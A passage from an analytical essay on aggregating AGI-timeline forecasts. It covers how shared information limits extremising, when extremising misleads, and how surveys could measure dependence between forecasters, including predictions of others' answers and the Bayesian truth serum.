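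Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, use a coin example to show why the right combined forecast depends on what information forecasters share. A coin is picked at random from a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin, and it lands heads when flipped. Anyone who sees the flip should put the probability that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. If two people both say 2/3 after seeing the same flip, the combined answer is still 2/3. If they saw different flips of that coin, it is 4/5. Both forecasts are 2/3 either way, so nobody can tell from them alone which answer is right.

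In a model where every forecaster has the same amount of information and every pair shares a proportion λ of it, the amount of extremising depends on

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)λ].

This is the formula for the effective number with λ in place of ρ. The table applies the model to ten forecasters who all say 60%, each using 5% of the information that determines the outcome.

| Information shared by each pair | Effective number | Justified probability |
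|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 3.6 | 83% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 66% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 61% |
| All | 1 | 60% |

An analyst who wrongly assumed that forecasters' information did not overlap would turn a mild opinion into near-certainty. Satopää and colleagues report that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremising, which they attribute to how much the members know and share. Timeline forecasters who read the same reports and one another's comments probably share information to a similar degree, though they may not know as much.

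Extremising can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that it should, strictly, push a forecast away from the prior probability, which is what people would have said before seeing their evidence. Suppose the prior for AGI by 2035 is 10% and two forecasters with separate evidence both say 40%. Each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by six, so the combined probability is 80%. Baron and colleagues' formula with *a* = 2 would lower the forecast to 31%, because it pushes forecasts away from 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) make the corresponding adjustment for quantities such as dates by moving the average away from the prior mean. Forecasters don't agree on what the prior for AGI is.

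Extremising a whole timeline also creates the false precision that an effective number is meant to expose. Epoch AI's pooled judgements gave a 24% chance of AGI or TAI by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 88% by 2100. Setting *a* to 2.43, as for the tournament's experts, would change these to 6%, 50% and 99%. The median would stay in 2045, but the uncertainty around it would shrink. As *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns, choosing *a* also gives analysts an extra degree of freedom, and there are no resolved AGI questions to constrain that choice.

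### Have AI timeline surveys asked the right questions?

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament probably collected the predictions required for pivoting. Hadshar reports that it used "reciprocal scoring" to reward accuracy on long-run questions, which usually means that forecasters earn rewards for predicting other forecasters' answers.

Those predictions might still be hard to use. Participants discussed the questions in teams for months, so they could partly observe what they are supposed to infer under pivoting. The groups were also small. Only five AI experts forecast whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, which is too few for the neutral pivot to be reliable.

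Other surveys have asked related questions that don't fit these methods. LEAP asked its panelists to predict how the panel would vote in 2030, rather than how their colleagues were answering at the time. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher, but an answer like "not much" doesn't give the size of the disagreement in years.

Adding the question to Metaculus wouldn't work while the site displays the community median, because users would repeat the median as their prediction of others' forecasts. The gap would then be close to zero, and pivoting would change almost nothing, no matter how much evidence the crowd shared.

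A survey could collect better evidence of dependence with a few short additions:

- Before showing any earlier results, ask for a forecast. Then show the median and allow a revision. The difference between the two answers measures how strongly the median pulls people.
- Ask which two or three reports, datasets or people influenced the forecast most, and how far it would move if the main one turned out to be wrong. Two people may both name METR when one would move by a year and the other by ten.
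- Ask what the other respondents will answer on average, before anyone sees the results.
- Ask how much of the relevant evidence available to others the respondent has seen. Baron and colleagues suggest a question like this for judging how much to extremise, though they expect the answers to be noisy.

Written explanations can partly replace the question about sources. Hadshar found that teams in the 2022 tournament cited Cotra's report and Karnofsky's forecasts as reasons for shorter timelines. But a team's summary doesn't show which members relied on these sources, and people may leave out a source they have forgotten or would rather not admit using.

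Respondents with a stake in the result might also manipulate it. Someone who wants an early date to win could predict that few others will choose it, which would make it look surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that rewards accurate predictions of the vote and answers that are more common than predicted. The rule can score answers without knowing the true date, so a survey could pay respondents before AGI arrives.

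### When the private evidence is wrong

All these methods assume that private evidence is right on average. Suppose that many forecasters base their private impressions on using AI for short programming tasks, and that these impressions make AGI look closer than it is. The forecasters would then share an error even though their experiences were separate, and pivoting would move the forecast towards that error.

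In the earlier example, a weight of 50% on shared evidence implied that the shared evidence pointed to 2042 and the private evidence to 2030. If AGI arrives in 2042, the plain average of 2036 is six years too early and the pivoted date of 2030 is twelve years too early.

Forecasters can also misjudge what is private. If everyone has read the same new report, which points to an early date, but each reader thinks few others have seen it, they will all expect other people to give later dates than their own. This produces the same three-year gap as real private evidence, and pivoting would move the forecast further towards the early date even though everyone had already counted the report. Asking forecasters about their sources would reveal the mistake, which is a reason to ask even in a survey that also collects predictions of others' forecasts.

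The surprisingly popular rule has a similar limit. Prelec and colleagues prove that, with ideal respondents, the rule finds the answer that best fits the available evidence. They acknowledge that this answer can still be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

Researchers could test these methods on AI questions that resolve within a year, such as benchmark scores or company revenues, by asking forecasters to predict the others' forecasts as well as the outcome. If pivoting beat the plain average on enough of these questions, that would be some reason to try it on AGI dates. The evidence would be weak, because the errors forecasters share about next year's scores may differ from those they share about when AI will be able to do everyone's job.
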